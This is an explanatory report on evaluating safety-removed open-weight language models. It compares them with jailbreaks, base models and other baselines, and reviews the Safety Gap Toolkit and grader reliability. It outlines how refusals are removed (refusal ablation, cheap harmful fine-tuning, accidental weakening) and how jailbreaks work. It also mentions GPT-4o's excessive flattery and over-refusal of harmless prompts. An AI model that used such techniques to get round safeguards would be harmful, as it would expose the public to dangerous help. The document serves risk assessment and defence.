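# Measuring what attackers gain when a model's safeguards are removed

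## What a safety-removed model is

A safety-removed variant is a copy of an AI language model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The aligned original is the model as its developer released it, with its trained refusals intact. Variants exist because some developers publish their models' trained parameters, or weights, which anyone who has them can change. Judging how much a variant helps an attacker requires knowing how models learn to refuse, why refusals are so easy to remove, and how else the attacker could get the same answers.

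### How a model learns to answer and to refuse

A language model is a network of numerical weights that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers build it in stages, starting with pretraining, in which they run an enormous body of text through the network and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts. The result, called a base model, has learned a great deal about chemistry, programming and the other subjects in the text, but developers have not yet trained it to follow or refuse instructions.

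Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of instructions carried out well, then reward good answers and penalise bad ones. Refusal training usually happens at this stage too. For example, OpenAI used post-training to teach its open-weight gpt-oss models to refuse requests for things like illicit advice (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

The stages differ greatly in size. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the full development history of six models from the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. The team pretrained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens (fragments of words), then on another 1.9 trillion from more selective text. The final round of training on demonstrations used about 330 billion. The team credits pretraining with most of the model's knowledge. It also mixed instruction-style examples into the early stages, so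 the line between a base model and an assistant is less sharp than the textbook account suggests.

Refusal training never catches every harmful request, so any comparison between a variant and its original starts from a model that already answers some of them. In the K2 Team's own tests, the largest model scored 0.976 out of 1 on refusing plainly harmful chat requests. As an agent with tools and a computer to operate, the same model fully refused only 58.2% of 194 openly malicious tasks. It also wrongly refused about half of the harmless prompts in two sets written to look suspicious, which gives people with no bad intent a reason to want the refusals removed.

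### Open and closed weights

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. Some developers offer an intermediate level of access by letting customers fine-tune a closed model. The customer supplies training examples, and the developer runs the extra training without handing over the resulting weights. "Open source" is a stricter term that normally also covers the training code and data, but the weights matter most to an attacker.

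Someone who downloads a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train the larger gpt-oss model, but it runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The smaller one needs 16 gigabytes of memory. The biggest open-weight models need more hardware. For example, the weights of the K2 Team's largest model take up 758 gigabytes in their standard form, and running it requires a server with several processors.

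### Why refusal comes off while knowledge stays

Refusal training mostly changes a model's willingness to answer harmful requests and has much less effect on its knowledge. Here, willingness means how often the model answers a harmful request, and ability means how good the answers are. Several lines of research have shown that one can change without the other.

An early statement of the idea comes from Jain and colleagues (2023), who argued that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It tends to add a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more fine-tuning can bring a hidden capability back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a quotation from them.

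Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, found that a model came to refuse more often during training without becoming less accurate. They put questions from public opinion surveys in the Middle East and North Africa to successive versions of OLMo-32B and compared its answers with those of real respondents. Over three stages of post-training, its refusal rate on the most sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 18.6% to 35.7%, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 0.599 to 0.670 and then held at 0.667. The researchers also identified the answer a model was leaning towards when it refused. Across the models they tested, these withheld answers were on average slightly closer to the survey data than the answers given freely. When the researchers suppressed the internal signal for refusal, the model gave the withheld answer. The sensitive set had only 29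 questions, though, and each required a single choice on a scale. A dangerous procedure has many steps, any of which the model may get wrong, so the result applies to hazardous knowledge only by analogy.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe refusal as a matter of routing. On their account, a model learns representations of harmful content in pretraining, and later training steers them towards a refusal at the output. They took aligned models that complied with almost no harmful requests and trained them further on 100 harmless examples. Compliance with harmful requests rose to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science exam questions fell by only about 10%. The refusal signal still built up from layer to layer in the altered model, but a stronger compliance signal overtook it. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusal. Starting the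 reply with a stock refusal phrase could halve the harmful answers without changing the weights, which would be hard to explain if the extra training had erased what the model had learned about harm.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews some studies which find that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. One study in the review attributes over 90% of the causal effect on safety behaviour to as few as 5% of a model's neurons. A safeguard that depends on so few neurons is easy to disrupt without affecting much else the model does.

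Removing refusals exposes what a model learned in pretraining but adds no new knowledge. OpenAI therefore filtered hazardous biology out of the gpt-oss pretraining text, although an attacker can try to add the missing knowledge with further training. Removal can also weaken a model, as a 10% loss on exam questions shows, so its effect on harder skills needs to be measured for each model and method.

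### The routes to a harmful answer

When a model refuses a request, attackers can use five types of methods to get the withheld answer. Only some of these methods produce a safety-removed variant of the model.

| Route | What changes | Access needed | Who can use it | What they can pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | The weights | The weights, or a closed provider's fine-tuning service | Skilled developers; well-equipped teams for the largest models | A finished copy, if they hold the weights |
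| Refusal ablation | The weights, without training | The weights | Skilled developers | A finished copy |
| Harmless fine-tuning that weakens safeguards | The weights | The weights, or a fine-tuning service | Anyone adapting a model, often unawares | A copy published in good faith |
| Jailbreak | Only the input | Ordinary use of any model, open or closed | Anyone | The input, for as long as it works |
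| Base model | Nothing | Published base weights | Anyone who can run the model and phrase requests to suit it | The public file itself |

*Harmful fine-tuning* is further training that makes a model comply with requests it was taught to refuse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Harmful fine-tuning is also possible without holding the model's weights. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that other researchers removed the protections from OpenAI's GPT-4 through the company's fine-tuning service. But customers of such a service never receive the altered weights, and the provider can screen their training examples or close their accounts.

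*Refusal ablation* edits the weights to suppress the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. The method comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity and found that models complied once it was removed. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods and found that ablation took less computing and harmed the quality of ordinary answers less. People who hold the weights can also alter a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the stored file.

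A model can also lose its safeguards by accident. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety* describes an experiment in which training Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model on grade-school mathematics problems weakened its refusals. The developer of a tutoring tool may never test for this. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that such a developer may then publish the model or offer it as a service, giving malicious users access to a weakened model.

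A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it also works on closed models and requires the least skill, especially when someone else has already published the input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that jailbreaking had become harder but that users could still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The K2 Team's largest model scored 0.918 on average across 20 jailbreak tests and 0.705 on one of the tougher sets. Those tests used fixed prompts, and the team warns that an attacker who adapts to the model's replies would probably do better. The provider of a closed model can watch for known jailbreaks and block them, but nobody can do that for a copy on a private machine. Attackers may also use open weights to look for weaknesses that similar closed models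 share.

A *base model* has had no refusal training, so there is none to remove. Zahraei and colleagues found that the base versions they tested refused almost nothing. However, a base model continues text and may not carry out an instruction, so getting useful work out of it takes some skill. It is also available only if the developer publishes it. The K2 Team released saved versions from every stage of training, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that models available only through a programming interface offer no base version for comparison.

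Using a safety-removed model can take less skill than making one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI with the developer Z.AI, sorts potential users into four tiers. Ordinary users run what others provide, skilled developers can alter a model on a single machine, professional teams can retrain it fully, and the best-resourced actors rival a developer's own staff. Altering the largest models takes computing and expertise that the lower tiers lack, but once one capable group removes a model's safeguards and publishes the copy, ordinary users can download it.

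### What the developer can no longer do

Besides training a closed model to refuse, providers filter requests and answers, check who their customers are, look for patterns of abuse and suspend accounts. These additional safeguards sit on the provider's servers, outside the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools trivial to disable. The developer also can't monitor requests to a private copy, leaving only indirect evidence, such as variants that people post in public or abuse of comparable closed models.

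A developer also cannot take back an open release, though it can always open a closed model later, as Tse and colleagues remark. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that Casper and colleagues report is downloaded over 3 million times a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them again. Corrections reach only the people who choose to install them.

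A closed model whose weights were stolen would be in the same position as an open-weight model, and possibly a worse one, because closed models are on average more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025. Once an open-weight model is released, only the safeguards inside its weights still constrain users, and further fine-tuning has so far defeated attempts to make those safeguards tamper-resistant.

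### A willing model and a more capable attacker

The danger of a variant that answers everything depends on how much its answers help an attacker. They may be wrong, or available in a library. Another open-weight model may already give the same answers, or a jailbroken closed model may give better ones. An attacker with good instructions also still has to obtain materials and carry out the work.

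Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained internal versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and in cyberattacks, and concluded that neither reached the level its safety policy labels "High". On most of the biology tests, at least one unmodified open-weight model that was already available scored close to the version trained for biology. The finding dates from August 2025 and concerns one model, so a stronger release or a different set of rivals could give a different result.

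Researchers use the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous help between a safety-removed variant and its aligned original. The gap measures how removal changes the model. An attacker's gain is called marginal uplift, which is how much the variant increases the chance of success compared with a stated alternative. Marginal uplift can be close to zero even when the safety gap is large, if the attacker already had an equally good source of help. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is cheap and available elsewhere, but observe that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such alternatives. Evaluations of any safety-removed variant should therefore measure how much more an attacker could do with it than with whatever they would have used instead.

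## Choosing what to compare the variant with

Marginal uplift is the difference between two chances of success:

marginal uplift = P(success with the variant) − P(success with the alternative)

The alternative is the baseline. Both probabilities must describe the same attacker attempting the same task with the same budget and time. Otherwise, the difference between them includes the effects of both the model and whatever else changed.

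Researchers also use "uplift" more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that it can mean any gain in human performance from access to AI, or only a gain that may create or increase a risk. The guidelines recommend naming the AI system, the outcome, the people concerned and what they would have had otherwise.

### Fixing the attacker, the task and the time

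Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how to set these terms for a closed AI assistant. Their attacker is a novice, meaning someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Experts then estimate p(t), the chance of success for an attacker who puts in an amount of time t, and f(t), how likely attackers are to persist for that long. With N attempts a year and damage D from each success, the expected yearly damage is

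R = N × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how long attackers persist. Clymer and colleagues calculate R with and without the assistant, and the difference is the uplift. An evaluator can apply the same formula to a safety-removed variant, with one p(t) for the variant and another for the chosen alternative.

Time matters because a model may mainly speed up the work. It could greatly help an attacker who would give up after a month but do little for one prepared to spend two years, who might have succeeded anyway. The formula treats attempts as independent and assumes that AI affects the risk only through the time an attacker needs. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

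The answer also varies within a field. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines each scenario by attacker, target and method, and its scenarios range from phishing by the least capable class of attacker to espionage by the most capable. A single uplift figure for "cyberattacks" would average over them all.

### The best alternative within reach

The right baseline is the best alternative that the attacker being studied can use. A weaker baseline overstates the gain from the variant by counting help the attacker already had, while a stronger one that the attacker could never use understates it.

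Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider when a company could weaken its safeguards without adding to the risk of misuse, given that a competitor's equally capable model is already less protected. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, their paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, gives three conditions that also help to decide what an attacker can really use. Attackers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The researchers think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold.

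An attacker may pick a famous model over a more helpful one they have never heard of. They may be used to a chatbot and unable to set up a downloaded model. They may also combine models, for example by planning the work with a capable closed model and using the safety-removed variant only for the steps that the closed model refuses. In that case, the fair comparison is between everything the attacker has with the variant and everything they have without it.

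### Five baselines for one attacker

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an attacker with some technical skill has three months and a fixed budget for one harmful task, and succeeds in 40% of attempts with the variant. The table gives the same attacker's success rate with five alternatives.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Success with the baseline | Marginal uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
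| Aligned original | What did removing the refusals change? | 12% | 28 points | 3.3 |
| Original, jailbroken | What does removal add for someone who can already get round the refusals? | 34% | 6 points | 1.2 |
| Base model | What does the variant add to a model that never learned to refuse? | 22% | 18 points | 1.8 |
| Best other available model | What does the variant add to the models already within reach? | 36% | 4 points | 1.1 |
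| Internet without AI | How much does the variant add to what people could do before AI? | 10% | 30 points | 4.0 |

All five subtractions are correct, so a critic could report an uplift of 30 points and a developer could report 4 points for the same model. If this attacker can use every alternative in the table, they would choose the other available model, so the variant's uplift for them is 4 points.

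The 28 points over the aligned original measure the effect of removal, much as the safety gap does, and overstate what this attacker gains.

The comparison with a jailbroken original depends on how good the jailbreak is. A clumsy jailbreak makes the variant look more useful than it is, and even a successful one can make the original's answers less accurate, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. The base model is a relevant comparison only if it is public and the attacker being considered has the skill to use it.

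Evaluators need to modify the other available models in the same way as the variant. If they remove the refusals from one model but test its rivals as released, they underestimate the rivals and overstate the uplift. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limitation in their study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

The internet baseline changes least from one model release to the next, and some quantitative risk modelers start from something like it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates what the models add. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), researchers estimate this addition by asking experts to translate results such as benchmark scores into changes in each probability.

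The closer the alternative's success rate is to the variant's, the more attempts the test needs to detect the difference. If 40% of attempts succeed with the variant and 36% with the alternative, a test with 100 attempts in each group has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points on the difference, so it could easily miss the 4-point uplift. It would clearly detect the variant's 30-point uplift over using the internet.

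### Differences and ratios

The ratio of two success probabilities can give the opposite impression from the difference between them. Suppose one variant raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, and another raises it from 36% to 40%. The first makes success ten times as likely, and the second makes it about 1.1 times as likely. Over 1,000 attempts, however, the first leads to 9 extra successes and the second to 40.

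*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Percentage points alone are not enough, because the harm also depends on the number of attempts and the damage from each success. Nine extra successes at starting an epidemic would be much worse than forty at stealing passwords. If a report gives the probability of success for both the variant and its comparison, readers can work out the difference and the ratio.

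### How the attacker changes the answer

Less skilled attackers have fewer alternatives they can actually use. A novice might be able to run a variant that someone else has prepared, but know no working jailbreak, be unable to get useful answers from a base model and not have heard of the other available model. The novice's only alternatives are then the aligned original and the internet. If the novice succeeds in 15% of attempts with the variant and 4% with the aligned original, the uplift is 11 points. An expert, who is far more dangerous, might succeed in 75% of attempts with the variant, 72% with the other available model and 70% with the internet alone, so the variant adds only 3 points.

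These numbers are invented too. The pattern can reverse if only an expert knows how to use what a model provides, so the attacker to study depends on the threat. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology concerns meaningful help to novices, while Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm in cybersecurity to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations.

The variant's uplift over jailbreaking depends on whether a provider can detect the jailbreak. The 34% in the table assumes that the attacker runs the original model on their own machine. If they use it through a provider's service instead, the provider may notice the jailbreak and close the account. Suppose this happens early in three out of four attempts and leaves the attacker with only the internet. Their overall chance of success falls to 16% (a quarter of 34% plus three quarters of 10%), and the variant's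 uplift over jailbreaking rises from 6 points to 24. An attacker who can download the other available model still succeeds 36% of the time without the variant, so their uplift stays at 4 points.

Clymer and colleagues treat a closed account as lost time. In their proposed tests, people trying to get past the safeguards keep their accounts, but evaluators tell them when they would have lost one and add a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If an attacker needs r answers and could get Q a day from an unrestricted model, the work takes r/Q days. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading them. For example, an attacker who has 90 days and loses 30 of them to jailbreaking and new accounts gets as far as they would have in 60 days with the unrestricted model. Users of a private copy of a variant avoid these delays.

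### The marginal-risk framework

The best-known method for making such comparisons comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Foundation models are general-purpose models such as those that produce text or images, and "open" here means open-weight. Several of the same researchers had argued a few months earlier that the critical question was the marginal risk of open models relative to closed models or to older technology, and that evidence of it was limited (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*). The 2024 framework, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, has six steps:

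1. Identify the threat. Name the misuse, the likely attackers, their resources and how they would carry it out.
2. Describe the existing risk. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, which may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Given those risks and defences, work out what open models add.
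5. Consider how easily society could defend against the added risk. Defenders can adapt, sometimes with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

The second term in the uplift formula is an attacker's chance of succeeding without the open model, which depends on the existing risk and defences. Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines, such as releasing a model only through a provider's service. For that baseline, they want evaluators to examine how well the provider's safeguards work, since a closed model is not automatically safe.

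They applied the framework to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers already had automated tools, the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models. Closed models also offered limited protection, because people often look for flaws for legitimate reasons and providers would struggle to pick out the malicious requests. This assessment was made in February 2024 and would need repeating for today's far more capable models.

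The marginal risk from open models was already considerable for sexualised images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but people could adapt open models to depict a specific person, and non-experts could easily use the adapted models. Many image models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and users could easily get round the safeguards. The researchers also pointed to several real incidents.

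Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies against the six steps, one for each type of misuse they had found in the literature. Six of the seven analyses were incomplete. They found no evidence of marginal risk in four studies (on targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons), partial evidence in two (on voice-cloning scams and non-consensual intimate images) and clear evidence in one (on computer-generated child sexual abuse material). Four of the seven studies did not state their uncertainties and assumptions.

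Most of the gaps came from missing baselines. Gopal and colleagues' 2023 biology study did not compare the model's help with what was already on the internet, or examine the risk from jailbroken or fine-tuned closed models. The disinformation study showed that language models made content cheaper to write but left out the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues thought probably mattered more.

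Seven studies are a small sample, and the researchers did not require them to have compared open models with anything. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot show on its own that open models increase the risk. A missing comparison is also not evidence that the uplift is small.

### Objections to marginal risk as a measure

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only known types of misuse and does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits. Other researchers object that when the baseline keeps moving, every new model can look safe while the total risk grows. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from a moving one that includes the most dangerous models already available.

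Suppose an attacker using only the internet has a 10% chance of success, and five models are released in turn, each raising that chance by 4 percentage points. If each evaluation compares the new model only with the best tool available before it, the measured uplift is always 4 points, even though the attacker's chance has tripled to 30% by the fifth release. Critics call this the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other models can be useful, but warns against relying on that comparison alone, especially for open weights, which nobody can withdraw.

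Developers also choose different baselines, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes, so their results are hard to compare. Developers could largely solve these reporting problems by publishing the uplift over the internet and over the best available model, along with the date and that model's name. This would not settle whether release decisions should depend on marginal or absolute risk.

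Naming the baseline does not help when several models are each enough to cause the harm. Koessler and colleagues describe a legal test of causation based on whether the harm would have occurred without the model. If two equally capable variants appear in the same week, and either would raise an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 36%, each has zero uplift over a baseline that includes the other. Yet an attacker with neither would be 26 percentage points less likely to succeed. Williams and colleagues compare this to a miner who has worked at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each company can argue that it made no difference, but some courts would hold them all liable. Evaluators can avoid this problem by also measuring the uplift from the whole group of models over a baseline that contains none of them.

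A comparison also requires reliable information about the other models. Williams and colleagues warn that developers may have to rely on what competitors publish, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a related criticism of Microsoft, whose assessment depends on how much risk other companies accept because it takes account of what Microsoft's models add to available open-weight models. The lack of reliable information is less serious when the competing model has open weights, because evaluators can download it, remove its refusals and run the same tests on both models, although each added competitor increases the cost.

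## Testing the model before and after removal

Evaluators ask the aligned original and the safety-removed variant the same questions and compare the answers to see what removal changed. For each model, they need to measure its compliance rate (the share of harmful requests it answers), its ability in the dangerous field, and its general quality (how well it handles ordinary questions). Comparing general quality shows whether removal damaged anything else.

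Testing both models on the same questions makes the comparison more precise. In a hypothetical example, the original model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The modified model misses 80 of those but correctly answers 60 that the original missed, so its score is 2 percentage points lower. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about 2.3 points, so the drop could be due to chance. If the evaluators had given each model a different set of 1,000 questions, the margin would have been about 3.6 points.

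### The Safety Gap Toolkit

In 2025, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, released a set of programs that runs this test on open-weight models. Dombrowski and colleagues measured a model's willingness to answer with one set of questions and its knowledge with another. They would have preferred to ask realistic dangerous questions and check the replies against experts' answers, but they knew of no benchmark that did this, and publishing one could help attackers.

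The toolkit removes refusals either by refusal ablation or by harmful fine-tuning on a few dozen dangerous requests with full answers. The researchers also fine-tuned models on harmless examples to imitate accidental weakening of the safeguards.

Existing sets of harmful requests dealt mostly with common crime, so the team made its own. A language model wrote open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and a safety classifier discarded the ones it labelled safe. This left 283 questions on biology, 312 on chemistry and 516 on cyberattacks, which the team published without answers.

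The toolkit tests knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. WMDP is a proxy benchmark, which means the questions are harmless but the answers indicate knowledge or skill useful for harm. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) counts 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity, and there are about 400 more on chemistry. Models rarely refuse these questions. The toolkit also takes whichever letter (A, B, C or D) the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, instead of relying on what the model writes. It can therefore test the knowledge of an original model that would have refused in writing.

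General quality comes from 100 trivia questions, with another language model grading the answers.

### Results for Llama 3

Dombrowski and colleagues tested five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions, and the altered models complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark, rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%, but barely changed when the researchers removed the refusals.

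Of the five models, the 70-billion-parameter one complied far more often than the others before its safeguards were removed, so removal could change less. The 405-billion-parameter model was too large for the toolkit to alter on the team's hardware. The researchers fine-tuned a compressed copy separately but could not ablate it, so the results for this largest model cover only fine-tuning.

To combine the measurements, the team multiplied compliance by accuracy and called the result effective dangerous capability. In these terms, the safety gap is:

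safety gap = (compliance × accuracy)variant − (compliance × accuracy)original

If removal leaves accuracy unchanged, the gap is accuracy multiplied by the rise in compliance. Suppose compliance rose by 90 percentage points at every model size. A model with 55% accuracy would have a gap of 0.50, and one with 85% accuracy would have a gap of 0.77. The measured gap did grow with model size in both Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

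The original models showed no such growth with size. Most scored below 0.05 because they refused requests, even though the larger ones had more knowledge. A developer who tested only the originals would have missed the growing danger. However, this pattern comes from two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

### How far the product can be trusted

The figures below are invented. They show how the product changes if a model is less accurate on harmful questions than on the harmless ones in the proxy benchmark.

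| | Compliance | Accuracy | Effective dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, using proxy accuracy | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.032 |
| Variant, using proxy accuracy | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Original, using true accuracy | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Variant, using true accuracy | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.475 |

The proxy gives a safety gap of 0.728, but the true gap is 0.455, so the proxy overstates it by 60%. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overstatement. Answering open-ended dangerous questions is probably harder than choosing among four options, and an attacker usually needs a whole procedure. If errors were independent, a model that gets single steps right 80% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 11% of the time.

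Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a model is equally likely to be right about the questions it answers and the ones it refuses. This assumption introduces much less error than the accuracy figure does. With compliance of 0.95 and accuracy of 0.80, the share of questions that the variant both answers and gets right must be between 0.75 and 0.80. For the original model, with compliance of 0.04, it must be between 0 and 0.04, so the gap would be between 0.71 and 0.80 however the two rates were related.

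Multiple-choice scores also start well above zero. Random guessing gives 25%, so a variant that knew nothing but complied 95% of the time would have an effective dangerous capability of 0.24. O'Brien and colleagues found that models could score even higher, 50–55% on WMDP-Bio, using only the answer options. The smallest Llama 3 model's 55% may therefore reflect very little knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues identified 868 questions that are harder to answer this way, and evaluators can report the score on those as well.

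These weaknesses affect the size of the gap more than its direction. Compliance rose so much in the Llama 3 tests that the gap would be large at any plausible accuracy. But a figure of 0.76 does not mean an attacker would succeed 76% of the time, and it cannot substitute for either of the probabilities in the marginal uplift formula.

### Grading the answers

A test with a thousand open-ended questions produces too many answers for experts to read, so evaluators use automatic graders. The simplest graders search for stock refusal phrases and count every other answer as compliance. More elaborate ones use a language model to judge the answer.

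Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built the grader that the toolkit uses. For each answer, a language model decides whether it is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The program rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The value of "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for conviction scores (0.75 + 1) / 2, or 0.875. A refusal scores zero, so an original model that always refuses scores zero however much it knows about the subject. The toolkit therefore needs a separate test of knowledge.

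Souly and colleagues compared several graders with the judgements of five people on 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a grader that searched for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 too high on average, because it gave full marks to vague or incoherent answers. The StrongREJECT grader's average score was within about 0.01 of the human average, and its typical error on a single answer was 0.08.

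Those answers were fairly easy to check because Souly and colleagues had chosen requests that a person with internet access could answer within an hour. But if a dangerous procedure takes years of training to assess, a grader may find a wrong answer specific and convincing, so experts would need to check at least a sample of the answers.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels on 89.5% of the first set and 93.0% of the second. The second set left out refusals, and people had judged only 73 of its 330 answers successful, so a grader that rejected every answer would have been right 78% of the time. One of the six reached 85.5% agreement, but more than a third of the answers it counted as successful were failures according to the human labels. A grader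 that often makes this error overstates how helpful a variant is.

Graders can also disagree about how much detail counts as help. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of safety across languages, replacing one grader with another raised the measured rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%. But the difference between versions of the same requests, which the study was designed to measure, fell only slightly, from 11.5 points to 9.9. A comparison can therefore stay stable when the absolute rates change, as long as the same grader marks both sides.

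Using the same grader before and after removal does not ensure a fair comparison if removal changes the kind of mistake the grader makes. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this on ten recent and older open-weight models and 42 ablated variants of them ("abliteration" is a popular name for refusal ablation). On the originals, a search for refusal phrases gave a refusal rate 2.6 points higher than a classifier trained to recognise refusals. On the variants, the gap was 8.4 points. Agreement between the two methods on individual answers fell from 0.73 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

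Disclaimers seem to explain much of the difference. Ablated models often answer a request but add a warning, and the phrase search counts these answers as refusals. An earlier comparison, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), found that a phrase search counted 72.2% of 900 answers as compliant, while a classifier counted 95.7%. Phrase searches can therefore understate the safety gap, as well as overstate the quality of the answers. Neither study had people check the disputed cases, so it is unclear which grader was more accurate.

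The compliance figure also depends on how thoroughly the evaluators removed the refusals. The 42 variants in Young's 2026 study still refused 31.5% of harmful requests on average, by the classifier's count, while eight ablated copies published by other people refused 6.4%. When Young repeated the removal on two small models with a different random starting point, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. An evaluator who makes one variant that still refuses has learned little about what a more persistent attacker would get.

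### What removal damages

In the toolkit study, fine-tuning made the models worse at answering ordinary questions. Their trivia scores fell by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models. The ablated models answered about as well as before. The WMDP scores did not reflect the damage from fine-tuning, probably because picking a multiple-choice option is easier than writing an answer.

Later measurements also show that ablated models keep most of their general knowledge. A common test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports changes of at most about 2 points on a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions, across six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. When the researchers removed a random signal instead of the refusal signal for comparison, scores changed by less than 1 point. Young's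 2025 study also found MMLU losses below 2 points.

The 2026 study tested reasoning, instruction following and coding as well as factual knowledge. Removing safeguards usually reduces ability only slightly, but it can badly damage an individual variant. The 42 variants' average scores across five benchmarks changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, and Young treats differences of 1 or 2 points as noise. Two of four extra variants made as a technical check lost an average of 8.1 and 21.4 points, and the worse of them lost 53 points on one coding test.

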